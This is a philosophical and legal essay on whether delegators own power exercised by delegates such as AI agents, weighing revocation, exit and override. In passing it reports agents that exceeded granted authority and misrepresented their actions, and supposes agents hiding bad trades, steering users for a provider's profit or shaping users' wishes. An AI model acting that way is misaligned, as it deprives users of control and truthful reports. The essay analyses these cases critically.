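# Revocation, exit and override as conditions for owning delegated power

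## What delegated capacity is and what it means to own it

A person or group delegates by handing a task, a decision or an authority to someone else, who then acts on their behalf. Whoever hands it over is the delegator (lawyers and economists say "principal"), and whoever acts for them is the delegate. A delegate can be a solicitor, a fund manager, a parliament, a company or an AI system. People delegate because it lets them do more than they could alone. This raises the question, in both political philosophy and law, of whether the extra power belongs to the delegator or to the delegate who exercises it.

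On one view, delegated power is the delegator's own as long as she can take it back without more hardship than she can bear. She can do this by ending the arrangement, moving to another delegate or stopping a particular act.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, counts an arrangement as delegation only if it assigns authority and responsibility along with the work, and with them accountability for the outcome. Multiplying two numbers on a calculator doesn't qualify, because it passes on only the work. Authority brings discretion. According to *Delegation-based conflicts between client and contractor*, a theoretical paper on autonomous agents, a delegator cannot spell out every step in advance, because the delegate is useful partly because it has local knowledge that she lacks, and a helpful delegate must often go beyond the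 literal request. Instructions alone therefore can't keep a delegate in line with what the delegator wants. Some of her control has to come from what she can do once the delegate has started to act.

The question is urgent now because companies sell AI agents that can spend money and make agreements for people who used to do these things themselves or delegate them to other people. Epoch AI's *One in five US workers now delegates tasks to AI* (2026) reports that 20% of 1,106 employed US adults surveyed in July said AI now does all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team once handed to a coworker or contractor.

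### Ruth and her agent

Ruth is a piano tuner who dislikes paperwork. A year ago she signed up for an AI agent. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) defined an AI agent for its survey respondents as a program that can interpret inputs, make decisions and take actions on its own to reach goals its user has set. Ruth's agent manages her savings by moving money between accounts and funds, answers her letters, and signs small contracts in her name, such as a phone plan or the insurance on her van.

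Her arrangement goes slightly beyond what the UK's Competition and Markets Authority found on the market in March 2026. In *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the regulator described a possible shift "from using tools to delegating outcomes", but noted that early shopping agents still asked users to confirm simple actions.

Ruth's delegated capacity is what she can bring about through the agent and could not bring about as well alone. She could compare savings rates herself, for example, but not every night or across sixty banks, as the agent can. Her delegated capacity also includes things she has never asked the agent to do, such as disputing a parking fine, if the agent could do them for her.

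Ruth deals with three separate parties. The first is the AI agent, which reads the letters, picks the funds and sends the messages. The second is the provider, the company that runs the agent. It sets the price, can replace the underlying model and can close Ruth's account. The third is the group of banks and firms that hold her money and contracts and treat the agent's messages as hers. If Ruth switches the agent off tonight, the provider will still have a year of her correspondence and the insurer will still have a signed policy.

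The line between system and provider also matters because an agent can work exactly as its provider intended and still serve Ruth badly. The Competition and Markets Authority warns that an agent may not be a "faithful servant" and may steer people towards products that are more profitable for someone else and less suited to them. Wheeler and colleagues raise the same worry about agents that are competent but tuned to a platform's commercial goals.

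Wheeler and colleagues treat delegation as a mix of four things: execution, collaboration, leadership and authority. Ruth might let the agent do all the work on a letter and keep the decision to send it, or she might give up both. The researchers asked 289 US adults about 45 possible uses of an agent, and asked those willing to hand over at least part of a task how they would want the AI to do it. In 48% of the answers the researchers could code, people wanted the AI to carry out the task or produce the result itself, and in 66% they wanted it to help or work alongside them (an answer could fall under both). In just under 9%, they explicitly kept a right to review, approve, override or make the final decision. That figure probably understates how many people want to stay in charge, since the question did not prompt anyone to mention control. Still, it may mean that people considering handing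 something over don't think first about how to get it back.

### Ownership, title and benefit

A delegator owns her delegated capacity when it is right to credit her with it as her own power. If the agent finds Ruth a better savings rate, did she get it herself, as she would have by spending an afternoon on the phone to the bank, or did something good merely happen to her?

Legal title doesn't settle who owns a delegated capacity, because title to something and the power to use it can be held by different people. Ruth's name is on her accounts whoever manages them. A person under guardianship may keep title to a house and savings while the guardian makes every decision about them, and a mayor can send out snowploughs that belong to the city.

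Benefiting from delegated power is not enough to own it. When a child's inheritance sits in a trust, the trustee holds the legal title and decides what to spend, while the child gets the benefit. Even if the trustee generously pays for school, a bicycle and a summer abroad, the child has no control over the money.

The political theorist Brian Barry, whose work is discussed in *Power and luck* (2012), distinguished power from luck. He defined power as a person's "ability to change outcomes from what they would otherwise have been" in the direction that person desires, and luck as getting what one wants without having done anything to get it. Such luck can be dependable enough for an observer to predict. Some people get what they want year after year because of the way their society works, without exercising any power. A child with a reliably generous trustee is lucky in this way.

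One objection is that the child seems to have power under a literal reading of Barry's definition, because asking for a bicycle changed the outcome in the direction the child wanted. Perhaps the child does have a little power, the power to ask. But everything after the request depends on the trustee's goodwill, and if that goodwill ends, the child can do nothing more. This is favour-dependence, in which a person gets what she wants only as long as a more powerful party chooses to let her have it. Barry's wording leaves open whether such influence counts as power. The conditional answer settles this by making power depend on what the person could do if the other party stopped obliging.

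From the outside, Ruth looks much like the child, in that she wants things and they happen. Any difference lies in what she could do if the agent or its provider stopped acting as she wished.

She need not do any of it in the meantime. If she has left the agent alone for a year because she likes the results, but would step in if they no longer matched her wishes, she has virtual control. While things go well, virtual control looks the same as inattention. Epoch AI found that workers used 66% of AI outputs as they came or with only minor edits. Some of those workers will have checked the work and found it good, and others will have stopped checking. The survey doesn't distinguish the two groups, and only the first clearly has control of any kind.

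Ownership also does not depend on how well the delegate performs. If the agent puts Ruth's money into a dull fund from a list she approved, the result is poor, but the power may still be fully hers. If it opens a credit line she never agreed to, it has acted outside the authority she gave it, even if the result is profitable. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026) had 20 university students each give five everyday tasks to an agent called OpenClaw. It measured output quality, trust and control separately to distinguish dissatisfaction with poor output from dissatisfaction with unauthorised action, which is what matters for ownership.

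Such cases do occur. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) draws on 163,487 user reports from eight Reddit communities. The failures it catalogues include agents that exceeded the authority their users had granted and agents that misrepresented what they had done. Reddit users choose what to post, so these reports are better evidence of the kinds of failure than of how common each one is. Misreporting matters especially because a delegator who doesn't know what her delegate did won't know she has reason to revoke the power she gave it.

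### Revocation, exit and override

Suppose Ruth learns that the agent is about to sign a two-year broadband contract she doesn't want. Override means blocking, stopping or reversing a particular action while the delegation continues, so she could block the contract and leave everything else as it is. Revocation ends the delegate's authority altogether, which she could do by cutting off the agent's access to her accounts and letters for good. Exit means moving the task to another delegate or provider, or taking it back oneself. Ruth could switch to another company's agent or go back to doing her own paperwork.

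| | Acts on | When the delegator can use it | What it leaves in place | What it cannot repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revocation | The delegate's whole authority | At any point in the delegation, if she can still reach the controls | Everything the delegate has already done, including contracts it signed | Completed trades, sent letters, and the loss of the capacity itself |
| Exit | The choice of who does the task | Once another delegate, or she herself, can take over | The task and her aims, and often the old provider's records | Time and money lost in the move, and any agent memory that stays behind |
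| Override | One action | Before the action takes effect, or afterwards if it is reversible | The delegation and the delegate's authority over everything else | Irreversible acts, acts she never hears about, and whatever led the delegate to choose badly |

The last column draws heavily on Tomašev and colleagues, who classify tasks by how reversible their effects are. Drafting an email is reversible, but sending it, executing a financial trade or deleting a database is not. So for Ruth, the same power can be very useful over one part of the agent's work and of little use over another. She can take her time overriding a draft email to her landlord, but she may have only a few seconds to override a share sale.

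If Ruth only revokes the agent's authority, she shows that it answered to her but loses the nightly search across sixty banks that she wanted it for. Exit to a comparable agent lets her keep that capacity and change only who supplies it. Tomašev and colleagues think delegators should be able to switch even mid-task, but concede that each switch brings overhead and waste. The Competition and Markets Authority adds that in closed systems consumers may struggle to move their data, their preferences or the agent's "memory" of them. If Ruth can't move these, the new agent starts out knowing much less about her than the old one did.

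All three powers can exist only on paper. Ruth's contract might let her cancel at any time, while the agent holds the only working passwords to six of her accounts. A right is substantive if its holder can exercise it in practice when it matters, so it is doubtful that Ruth's right to cancel is substantive. In the extreme case, delegation is irrevocable, meaning that the delegator cannot end it at all, or can end it only by accepting a loss she cannot bear. By this definition, a contract with a generous exit clause is as irrevocable as one with no exit clause if leaving would ruin the delegator.

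### Three forms of the thesis

The claim that ownership depends on revocation, exit and override can mean at least three things, and evidence for one may not support the others.

The weak form of the thesis is that a delegator owns more of what she can do through her delegate if she has the powers and can use them without undue hardship. Ownership here comes in degrees, so Ruth owns more of her capacity with an override than without one, and still more if she can also switch. The weak form allows for other sources of ownership, such as having set the agent's aims. A case where a delegator gained one of the powers in usable form but was no more in charge than before would count against it.

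Under the strong form, someone who can't revoke, leave or override has the delegated capacity only on loan and doesn't own it. On this view, even if Ruth chose the agent carefully or wrote its instructions herself, without any of these three powers she is in the position of the child with the trustee, however good the results. Most of the support for the strong form comes from the economist Amartya Sen's and the philosopher Philip Pettit's theories of freedom and control. A single convincing case of someone who has none of the three powers and still owns what her delegate does would refute it.

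The sufficiency form holds that having all three powers, and being able to use them without too much hardship, is enough for a delegator to own the capacity. The difficult cases are people who have all three powers but see no reason to use them. Ruth's agent might misreport what it does, or might have persuaded her over the months to want whatever it was going to do anyway. In either case, she would never stop it, even though she could at any moment.

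Under the strong form, a delegator must have at least one of the three powers to be an owner, while under the sufficiency form, having all three makes her one. Neither form settles whether a delegator is an owner if she can override single actions but can neither end the arrangement nor leave it.

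## The argument that power is yours only if you can take it back

The idea that a person can own power that someone else exercises comes from a debate about liberty. In 1970 Amartya Sen published the "liberal paradox", a proof that no rule for turning individual preferences into a collective choice can handle every mix of preferences, follow unanimous wishes and still leave at least two people decisive over matters in their personal sphere. Other theorists then asked whether a person must make a choice herself to be decisive, or whether it is enough that things turn out as she would have chosen.

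Sen argued in 1983 that a person can have liberty without making the choice herself. She has direct control when she picks between two options, and what Sen called indirect liberty when someone else decides as she would have. In his example, which Pettit discusses in *Capability and Freedom* (2001), a patient who does not want a certain treatment loses consciousness. Her doctors think she is less likely to recover without it, but they withhold it because they know she would have refused. Sen thought this served her liberty well, even though she made no choice while unconscious. He held the same view of police who prevent street crime on behalf of people who don't want to be mugged.

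On Sen's view, Ruth may lose no liberty when her agent moves money while she sleeps, because what matters is whether the money goes where she would have sent it. If only direct control counted, she would lose some liberty every time. Pettit adds that the choice she would have made must reflect something about her as she actually is, such as a settled dislike of risk. An agent that acted on what Ruth might want after a degree in finance might not serve Ruth as she is now.

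Sen and Pettit wrote about freedom, which is not quite the same as owning a capacity. Their arguments apply to ownership only if a capacity is a person's own to the extent that its results depend on what she wants. If all the credit went to whoever does the work instead, nobody could own delegated power on any terms, and a company director could take no credit for anything her staff did.

### When a preference is decisive

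The political philosopher G. A. Cohen objected in 1994 that Sen often saw liberty where people had got what they wanted by accident. Pettit tightens the definition, though he does not defend everything Sen wrote. A preference is decisive only if a person gets the result because she prefers it, and merely satisfied if she would have got it whatever she preferred.

The difference is easiest to see when delegator and delegate disagree. The doctors in Sen's example would rather give the treatment, so the patient's wishes must be what stops them. If they had thought the treatment useless, they would have withheld it anyway, and her wishes would have played no part. Likewise, Ruth's account statement will look the same whether her agent puts her in a low-fee fund because she dislikes fees or because that fund pays the provider a commission this year.

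The police are a harder case, because no single resident directs them. Pettit argues that they prevent street crime because citizens in general want them to, and that if the police stopped, citizens would force them to change. Each resident shares in this control as long as she wants what the others want. He concedes that such control is modest and collective. It also does little for people with unusual wishes. If Ruth wants her older customers to get their letters by post, her provider's fear of losing thousands of other customers won't help her, because they are happy with email.

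Pettit then requires that a preference be decisive whatever its content. Suppose Ruth's agent will buy any van insurance she likes as long as it comes from one particular company. If she likes that company, she gets what she wants every year. But if this were enough for freedom, she could become free by learning to like the only company on offer, and a prisoner could become free by learning to prefer prison. Sen accepts this requirement too. In standard consumer theory, removing every option except the one a person would have picked leaves her no worse off, and Sen thinks this gets freedom wrong.

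Pettit's last requirement, which Sen did not state, is that a person's preference be decisive whether or not others feel kindly towards her. He imagines an oil-rich ruler who decides, perhaps on a whim, to spend his income on his poor subjects. The ruler pays for food centres, foreign teachers, cheap public helicopters, and flights to the best hospitals abroad for the seriously ill. He is also happy for anyone to decline. His subjects therefore get what they prefer, whatever that is, but only because he feels like providing it. Their preferences are favour-dependent, like those of a child with a generous trustee.

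The argument against favour-dependence has the same structure as the one about the prisoner. If dependence on favour didn't matter, a servant could become free by learning to flatter a difficult master, or by no longer minding that she had to. Most people would say that she had found a way to live with being unfree. But everyone relies on someone's goodwill for something, and Pettit admits that favour-dependence comes in degrees and that deciding how much is too much takes judgement or stipulation.

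Cohen took a different view of cases like the oil ruler's. He thought that what matters is a person's access to good things, and that she has access to whatever she actually has, however she came by it. Pettit suspects that Cohen overlooked the problem of favour rather than meaning to dismiss it. Cohen may still have a point about how well the subjects are living, since the sick do get treated. But the fact that they get treated doesn't show that the power to obtain treatment is theirs.

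Cohen also accused Sen of having an "athletic" picture of the good life, in which people flourish only by actively running their own affairs. If that were right, a delegator would have to stay active to own anything. Sen denied it, and Pettit's account shows that the charge fails because a preference can be decisive even when the person who holds it does nothing.

### Control on standby

Ruth has done nothing about her savings for a year. She was in control during that year only if something connected what the agent did to her wishes while she wasn't paying attention.

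Pettit describes several possible connections. The delegate might follow her current statements or past instructions. It might act on its own guess about what she wants, knowing that she will dismiss it if it guesses badly. Or it might work under any other constraint that makes it likely to satisfy her preferences, with her accepting the arrangement only for that reason. In this last case her control is virtual. Moen (2023), in *Republican Freedom and Liberal Neutrality*, describes citizens with virtual control of their government as on standby, ready to speak out when they learn of an abuse. Pettit's later essay *Freedom in the Spirit of Sen* separates the distinction between active and virtual control from Sen's distinction between direct and indirect control. Ruth's control is indirect whenever the agent acts for her, but it is active if she sends instructions every morning and virtual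 if she leaves the agent alone.

Good results alone can't distinguish Ruth from someone who is merely lucky, so the difference must lie in the possibility of dismissal or review. The threat of dismissal can influence a delegate in advance, because a solicitor who fears losing a client tries to guess her wishes correctly. A software agent may not mind being dismissed, although the company that runs it presumably minds losing a subscription. Review doesn't depend on fear, because even if neither the agent nor the company cares what Ruth thinks, her preference still determines what happens in the long run if she notices the bad results and can change the arrangement.

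Revocation gives Ruth the clearest threat, but only limited control. If the agent buys fund A and she prefers fund B, revocation gets her out of A but not into B. She can decide whether the agent acts for her, but she can decide what it does only if the provider complies in response to her threat.

Ruth can use exit to get fund B itself, if another provider will buy it or she can buy it herself. Exit is also her best protection against favour-dependence, because a delegator who can get the same service elsewhere doesn't need to please anyone. The protection fails if every provider steers its customers towards the same few funds, since Ruth could then keep switching without getting any closer to B. This is a problem even for the weak form of the thesis, on which each usable power should leave her more in charge.

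Override deals with deviations too small to justify leaving. If switching providers would take Ruth a weekend, an agent could repeatedly go against her wishes in ways that each bother her slightly less than losing the weekend would, without giving her a reason to leave. The ability to block single actions lets her stop these deviations, at least when she hears about them in time.

### The patient who cannot revoke

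The unconscious patient can't end her doctors' authority, move to another hospital or stop the surgeon. The strong form of the thesis implies that someone with none of these three powers has her capacity only on loan, so it seems to be false if the decision about her treatment is still hers.

If the doctors do as the patient wished out of kindness, and could have ignored her without consequence, her preference was favour-dependent. By Pettit's standard the decision wasn't hers, even though it went her way. But if her sister has the authority to take them off the case on her behalf, then even though the patient can't do anything herself, the doctors would have to respect her wishes, including any they thought foolish.

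Pettit allows people to control a government through others who act for them, such as members of a consumer movement, as long as they accept this representation because it serves their preferences. So the strong form of the argument can require only that someone other than the delegate be able to hold the delegate to the delegator's wishes. The delegator need not be able to step in personally at every moment. This requirement is considerably weaker, but it still rules out most irrevocable delegations.

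The patient is also unusual in that she forms no new wishes while unconscious. A large part of the point of revocation is that people change their minds, and hers can't change until she wakes. If she then asks for the treatment and the doctors still refuse because of what she said last week, they are no longer serving her liberty in Sen's sense. (People sometimes want their earlier instructions to win in such a conflict, but that is a reason for giving up revocation on purpose.)

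Another possible exception is a delegate who gains or loses along with the delegator. Pettit notes that rulers who have to live under their own laws have a reason to respect the wishes of the ruled, even if nobody threatens them. But he treats this as a form of control only if people accept the arrangement because it has that effect. Ruth's provider might similarly take its fee as a share of her gains. Acceptance means little from someone who had no way to refuse, though, so such a fee might get a trapped customer better service without giving her control.

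### A loyal delegate for life

Now suppose Ruth is awake, and her agent holds the only credentials to her accounts. She can't end its authority, no other provider can take over, and she can't block what it does. But the agent is perfectly loyal. It does what she wants, changes course when she changes her mind, and would stop if she asked.

Ruth can end the delegation by asking the agent, but only as long as the agent is willing to comply. This makes her apparent power of revocation a favour from the agent.

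Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, considers a similar relationship in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*, where law and custom give Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Even if Torvald is entirely well-meaning and regrets having this power, on Pettit's view he still dominates her, because domination consists in having the power to interfere in someone's important choices more or less at will, whether or not one uses it. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), he defines freedom as not being subject to another's will, "even a benevolent other". This is the republican theory of freedom, named after the Roman republic. Moen explains that, for Pettit, an official's good character may make abuse less likely, but only an external constraint can put it out of the official's reach.

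Pettit's earlier paper gives another reason to distrust the loyal delegate. He argues that an agency strong enough to stop people from opting out of a benefit is presumably also strong enough to stop them from opting in. If the agent is strong enough to keep Ruth from leaving, it could also keep her from her own savings.

If the provider can change the agent's design with an overnight update, the provider has the power, even if the agent is loyal by design and so, unlike Torvald, could never want to cross her. In his 2026 paper, Pettit allows that collective bodies can dominate people, and he lists the relationship between corporations and their consumers as one in which this may happen.

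Probably the best counterexample to the strong form, even as amended, is a delegate that no one can alter and that follows Ruth's changing wishes because it can do nothing else. Pettit counts any system as an agent if it can reliably pursue goals as circumstances change, guided by its representation of those circumstances. Ruth's software would seem to qualify. It could lock her out if its will changed, so on a literal reading it dominates her. But its will can't change, so it is odd to say that she is at its mercy. Such a delegate might be more like a limb than a master. Real software doesn't fit this case well, since companies constantly revise their products.

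### Power that nobody is likely to use

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, two liberal critics of the republican theory, think the loyal delegate shows what is wrong with that theory. They start from a narrower idea of freedom. In *Social Power and Negative Freedom* (2007), Carter counts people as unfree to do something only if others have made it impossible. If a neighbour builds a three-metre wall that I cannot climb, I am unfree to enter his garden. If the wall is two metres high and I can just scramble over it, I am free to enter, however unpleasant the climb.

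Carter and Kramer distinguish single freedoms from a person's overall freedom, which depends on which combinations of actions are open to her and how likely it is that someone would block each combination if she tried it. Moen reports Kramer's example of Barry, a bully who stops Ernest from eating an apple now but will let him eat it later if he grovels first. Grovelling gives Ernest no new freedom, because he was already free to grovel now and eat later. But Barry has removed every course of action in which Ernest eats the apple without grovelling. Carter and Kramer can therefore explain why it is bad to depend on a bully's favours without treating unused power as a loss of freedom in itself.

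On this way of counting, Ruth loses very little freedom by having a reliable irrevocable delegate. She can do almost everything she could do before, in almost any combination, because the agent will help her with all of it. If it refused ever to stand down, she would lose the freedom to dismiss it and to carry out any plans that depended on dismissing it. But it would stand down if asked, so she keeps nearly all of that freedom too. In *The Impossibility of "Freedom as Independence"*, Carter and Shnayderman (2018) give the liberal reply to such cases. They argue that power extremely unlikely to be used is unrealistic, but that if it did exist, the person under it would have no cause for constant fear and there would be no reason to call her unfree.

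Carter and Shnayderman also argue that if the bare possibility of interference made people unfree, nobody would ever be free to do anything. For example, a man's wife could stab him with a kitchen knife while he naps. They use this example against a rival theory, "freedom as independence", which treats all interference as a loss of freedom. Republicans can answer that the wife couldn't do it with impunity, because the law would punish her. But Carter and Shnayderman think Pettit's own theory still faces the problem in one case, since some group might always seize the state and then do as it liked to everyone.

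Pettit replies by distinguishing two kinds of possibility. It may be possible *for* someone to interfere with a person, because he already has the power and need only decide to use it. Or it may be possible *that* someone will come to have such power. Only existing power dominates the person. A future coup and Torvald turning nasty are both worth worrying about in proportion to how likely they are. But Nora can also complain about Torvald's power itself, however unlikely he is to use it. Ruth can make the same complaint about her agent, which already controls her accounts, but not about a hacker who might one day break into them.

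This answers the charge that republican freedom is impossible, at least where the threat comes from people who might form a hostile group but haven't yet. It doesn't show that power is bad when there is no real risk that it will be used. Carter and Kramer can accept Pettit's distinction and still ask what Nora has lost if Torvald will certainly never act.

The disagreement makes little practical difference in most cases. Kramer points out that the best way to keep people from using oppressive power is usually to stop them from acquiring it. Moen argues that both theories call for much the same institutions, as long as republicans ask only that people pass what Pettit calls the eyeball test. People pass if they are secure enough to look one another in the eye without reason for fear or deference. Carter notes in *How are Power and Unfreedom Related?* (2008) that the two theories could agree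 in their judgements either because domination is a kind of restriction on freedom in his sense or because it is something separate that usually comes with such restriction.

The two views disagree about the loyal delegate, which has complete power over Ruth and no chance of misusing it. On Carter and Kramer's view, strong enough evidence of reliability could justify giving up all three powers, while on Pettit's, no amount of such evidence would make the capacity hers. More data about delegates won't settle this, since the two sides could agree on every probability, but it will affect how often the question comes up. A delegator who can never withdraw needs a delegate that stays reliable for as long as the arrangement lasts, through changes in its management and in her own wishes. If she has misjudged it, she can't correct the mistake. So someone who cares only about probabilities still has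 good reason to want a way out of most real delegations.

Niko Kolodny, whose 2023 book is the target of Pettit's 2026 paper, thinks instead that the basic wrong is subordination, in which one person stands below another in a social hierarchy. Subordination requires that the people involved exercise, welcome or submit to the difference in power, which by Pettit's account means that a truly goodwilled Torvald would solve Nora's problem. Kolodny also thinks that only natural persons can subordinate one another. Neither Ruth's agent nor the company behind it could therefore be her superior in this sense, although the people who run the company perhaps could. He thinks exit matters because inequalities of power are less objectionable when people can readily escape them.

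Pettit's theory seems to fit the delegation problem better, since Ruth's trouble would be that the company controls her money, whatever her place in a hierarchy. Domination, unlike subordination, also doesn't depend on her noticing it. If she later discovers that the provider could have locked her out at any time last year, she has learned something about how free she was then.

### Three powers and still no owner

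Suppose instead that Ruth can easily revoke, leave and override. On the sufficiency form, this makes the agent's power hers. Pettit's definition of virtual control suggests that it may not, because virtual control requires that she go along with the arrangement only because it serves her preferences. Ruth doesn't meet this condition if she isn't ready to use her options, for example because she forgot about the agent in March, or because she can't face the paperwork and would let the agent carry on even if it bought funds she hated.

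People can own powers they are too lazy to use, and this objection doesn't deny that. Ruth's piano-tuning skills are still hers if she doesn't use them for a month. But no pianos get tuned during that month, whereas her agent keeps acting while she does nothing. If she would let anything it does pass, the agent doesn't answer to her, and she owns only the power to take charge of it, not what it does in the meantime.

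Deception causes a different failure, because false reports can leave Ruth with no reason to step in even if she is willing to. Pettit counts misrepresenting a person's options to her as interference with her choice, along with removing or penalising them. An agent that hides a bad trade therefore interferes with Ruth's decision about whether to keep it, even though all her controls still work. The test that Pettit and Sen apply to the contented prisoner implies that she would also be unfree if the agent had gradually shaped her wishes to match its conduct.

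Finally, the powers themselves may depend on the provider's goodwill. If the provider offers Ruth a cancel button this year but can remove it next year without asking anyone, she can cancel only for as long as the provider lets her. She is still better off than a customer with no button, but her control would be independent of the provider's goodwill only if something outside the provider, such as a law or a contract she could enforce, kept the button there.

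The sufficiency form would be more plausible if it also required the delegator to be well informed, ready to act, free of manipulation and secure in her powers. But much of its plausibility would then come from these added conditions rather than from her ability to take the power back.

### Which form each view supports

Sen's indirect liberty supports the weak form at most. Revocation, exit and override make things more likely to go as a person would have chosen, but the patient in his example has liberty without them. Carter and Kramer's view also leads to the weak form, and makes the value of each power depend on how likely the delegate is to interfere. Kolodny's treatment of escapable inequalities gives some support to the weak form for exit in particular. Cohen's view doesn't support any form of the thesis, because he cared about what people have and not about whose power provides it.

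Of these theories, only Pettit's supports the strong form, and only if it is amended to let someone else hold the powers on the delegator's behalf. That support also depends on accepting that power over a person is objectionable even if no one will ever use it against her. None of the theories supports the sufficiency form, and Pettit's definition of virtual control counts against it.

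## Withdrawing the delegation

On Pettit's view, delegated power stays a person's own only if she, or someone acting for her, can take it back without relying on the delegate's goodwill. *Translatio versus Concessio* (Ellerman 2005) traces the history of a similar dispute, which began among medieval lawyers, about the Roman emperor. The Roman jurist Ulpian had written that the emperor's wishes had the force of law because the Roman people had yielded their power to him in an enactment, the *lex regia*. Both sides accepted that the people had consented but disagreed about what they had consented to.

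Some lawyers read the enactment as a *translatio*, a permanent transfer of the people's power to make law. The emperor now owned that power and ruled in his own name. Others read it as a *concessio*, in which the people let the emperor use their power but still owned it. Marsilius of Padua and Bartolus of Saxoferrato defended the *concessio* reading in the fourteenth century. They saw a ruler as an official whom the people had appointed and could dismiss.

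Grotius and Hobbes later defended outright transfer. Grotius reasoned that if one person may sell himself into slavery, a whole people may hand over all of its right to govern itself. Ellerman points out that both readings start from consent, so we can't use it to choose between them. Likewise, Ruth's agreement to her provider's terms doesn't show whether she lent the agent her power or gave it away.

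The dispute also raises a problem for the idea that revocation makes delegated power one's own. Bartolus held that the people could dismiss their ruler because the power was theirs, whereas the strong form of the thesis holds that the power is theirs only because they can dismiss him. If Bartolus is right, the people could lose the ability to dismiss an emperor, perhaps because he controlled the army, and still own the power he was using, much as the owner of a stolen bicycle still owns it. A defender of the strong form can reply that such a people owns only a claim to the power. This reply seems right if owning a capacity means deserving credit for its results, since it would be strange to credit the people with laws they could not stop.

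Ellerman thinks that people can't give away power over their own actions, whatever they sign. If Ruth lends a neighbour her shovel, the neighbour decides where to dig and is responsible for the hole. If she instead promises to obey the neighbour, she still chooses whether to follow each order, and she shares responsibility for what they do together. Courts recognise this shared responsibility when an employee commits a crime on an employer's orders. But the argument concerns a person's own conduct, and Ruth's savings are more like the shovel. She can let someone else make every decision about them, so Ellerman's argument doesn't show that she couldn't give that power away for good.

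### Lending authority to an agent

Someone who authorises an agent under the common law today lends power in roughly Bartolus's sense. In *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, DeMott describes agency as a relationship in which the agent agrees to act on the principal's behalf and subject to the principal's control. Without that control there is no agency. In *Hollingsworth v. Perry* (2013), for example, the US Supreme Court held that the sponsors of a successful California ballot measure could not defend it in court as the state's agents, partly because neither the state nor its citizens controlled how the sponsors ran the case.

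A principal's control includes the power to end the agent's authority, even in breach of contract. Suppose Ruth hires a human bookkeeper on a two-year contract and dismisses him after six months for no good reason. She may owe him damages, but he can no longer sign anything for her. Lawyers say she had the power, but not the right, to revoke his authority.

An old textbook on agency law, reproduced online as Chest of Books' *Sec. 91. By Terms Of Original Agreement*, applies the rule to an agent who sells land on commission. The owner can revoke the agent's authority at any time, even though the agent loses his fees, because a claim for damages protects the agent just as well. Calling the agency "irrevocable" may make the owner liable for damages, but the agent ordinarily still loses his authority.

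The main exception protects lenders. In *Hunt v. Rousmanier*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 1823, Rousmanier had borrowed money from Hunt and offered his interest in two ships as security. On a lawyer's advice, Hunt took, instead of a mortgage, a power of attorney to sell that interest. Rousmanier then died, and Hunt tried to use the power to recover his money.

Chief Justice Marshall held that Rousmanier could not have revoked this power while he was alive, because he had bound himself not to in return for the loan. But the power ended when he died, because Hunt could sell the ships only in Rousmanier's name, and no one can sell in a dead man's name. The power would have survived only if an interest in the ships themselves, and not just in the proceeds of selling them, had passed to Hunt with the power, because he would then have been "a principal acting in his own name".

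American lenders now get more protection. Ham's *Irrevocable agencies* describes the rule in the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of the law by the American Law Institute. A power given as security survives attempted revocation, incapacity and even the principal's death, as long as the underlying obligation survives too. The power ends when the debtor meets that obligation, the person it protects gives it up, or using it becomes illegal or impossible.

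This exception fits the strong form of the thesis fairly well. Hunt would use his authority to sell Rousmanier's ships if Rousmanier failed to pay, quite possibly against Rousmanier's wishes, so few people would describe it as Rousmanier's own power. Ruth would be in a similar position if her provider lent her £2,000 for tools and took the authority to collect what her customers owed her as security. She probably couldn't end that authority before repaying the loan. If the provider had lent her nothing and only called its authority irrevocable, she could end it and at worst owe damages.

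### An owner for tax purposes

In one clear case from US tax law, a power to revoke was enough to make income count as a person's own. In 1922 a man named Corliss put a fund in trust, with the income to go to his wife for life and the fund then to go to their children. He kept the power to change or abolish the trust whenever he liked. The trustees paid the 1924 income to his wife, but the government taxed him on it. He sued to get the tax back, arguing that the income had never been his.

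The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Corliss in *Corliss v. Bowers* (1930), upholding the constitutionality of a federal law that taxed the maker of a trust on its income if he could take the fund back during the year. Justice Holmes wrote that taxation is less concerned with the refinements of title than with "actual command over the property taxed". If a man tells his bank to pay his income to a friend until further notice, nobody doubts that he can be taxed on it. He has title to the money, but Holmes thought this meant only that he could stop each payment before it took place, as Corliss could with the payments from his trust.

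Corliss had something close to virtual control. The income went to his wife because he did nothing to stop it. Much like the child with the generous trustee, she had the money only as long as he chose not to take it back. Holmes thought it made no difference whether Corliss gave permission by agreeing or by failing to object.

A 2026 US Tax Court decision still quotes the ruling, according to Go Syfert's *Corliss v. Bowers* page, which tracks later citations of the case. But Holmes said explicitly that he was speaking about taxation. A government has its own reasons to tax whoever holds the power to revoke, because otherwise people could lower their tax bills by lending income to relatives.

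Revocation would also return more to Corliss than to Ruth. He would get the fund back and could spend the income himself, while she would lose the nightly search along with the agent. *Corliss* therefore supports the claim that the money an agent handles is Ruth's better than it supports the claim that the agent's abilities are hers.

### When the delegator can no longer revoke

Someone in a coma can't revoke an agent's authority, so the traditional rule ends that authority automatically. Under a section of the Montana Code Annotated, *Circumstances that terminate agency not coupled with interest* (2023), an ordinary agency ends when the principal revokes it, dies or loses the capacity to make contracts, at least for anyone who has notice of the event.

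Many people appoint an agent so that somebody can pay their bills if they fall ill. A durable power of attorney allows this because it stays in force after its maker loses capacity. Under the Utah Legislature's *Termination of power of attorney or agent's authority* (2024), only a non-durable power ends with incapacity. The maker can revoke a durable power by a method set out in the document or, unless the document rules out other methods, in any way that gives clear and convincing evidence of her intention. Someone who can no longer form or express an intention can't revoke it in either way.

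A durable power therefore leaves the agent with full authority just when the person who gave it can no longer take it away. A person with dementia may be in this position for years, rather than the few hours the patient in Sen's example was unconscious. On the amended strong form, she still owns what the agent does if a court or a relative can remove a bad agent on her behalf, but not if nobody can.

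If a woman tells her daughter exactly which bills to pay and which house never to sell, those instructions still seem to be hers even if she falls ill the next day. But over ten years the daughter will make many choices that the instructions don't cover, and if nobody can review those choices, it is harder to see why the mother should get credit for them.

A software agent could create the same gap by accident. If Ruth fell into a coma, her agent would keep moving money between banks because it couldn't detect that she was ill.

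### A right to revoke that nobody can sell

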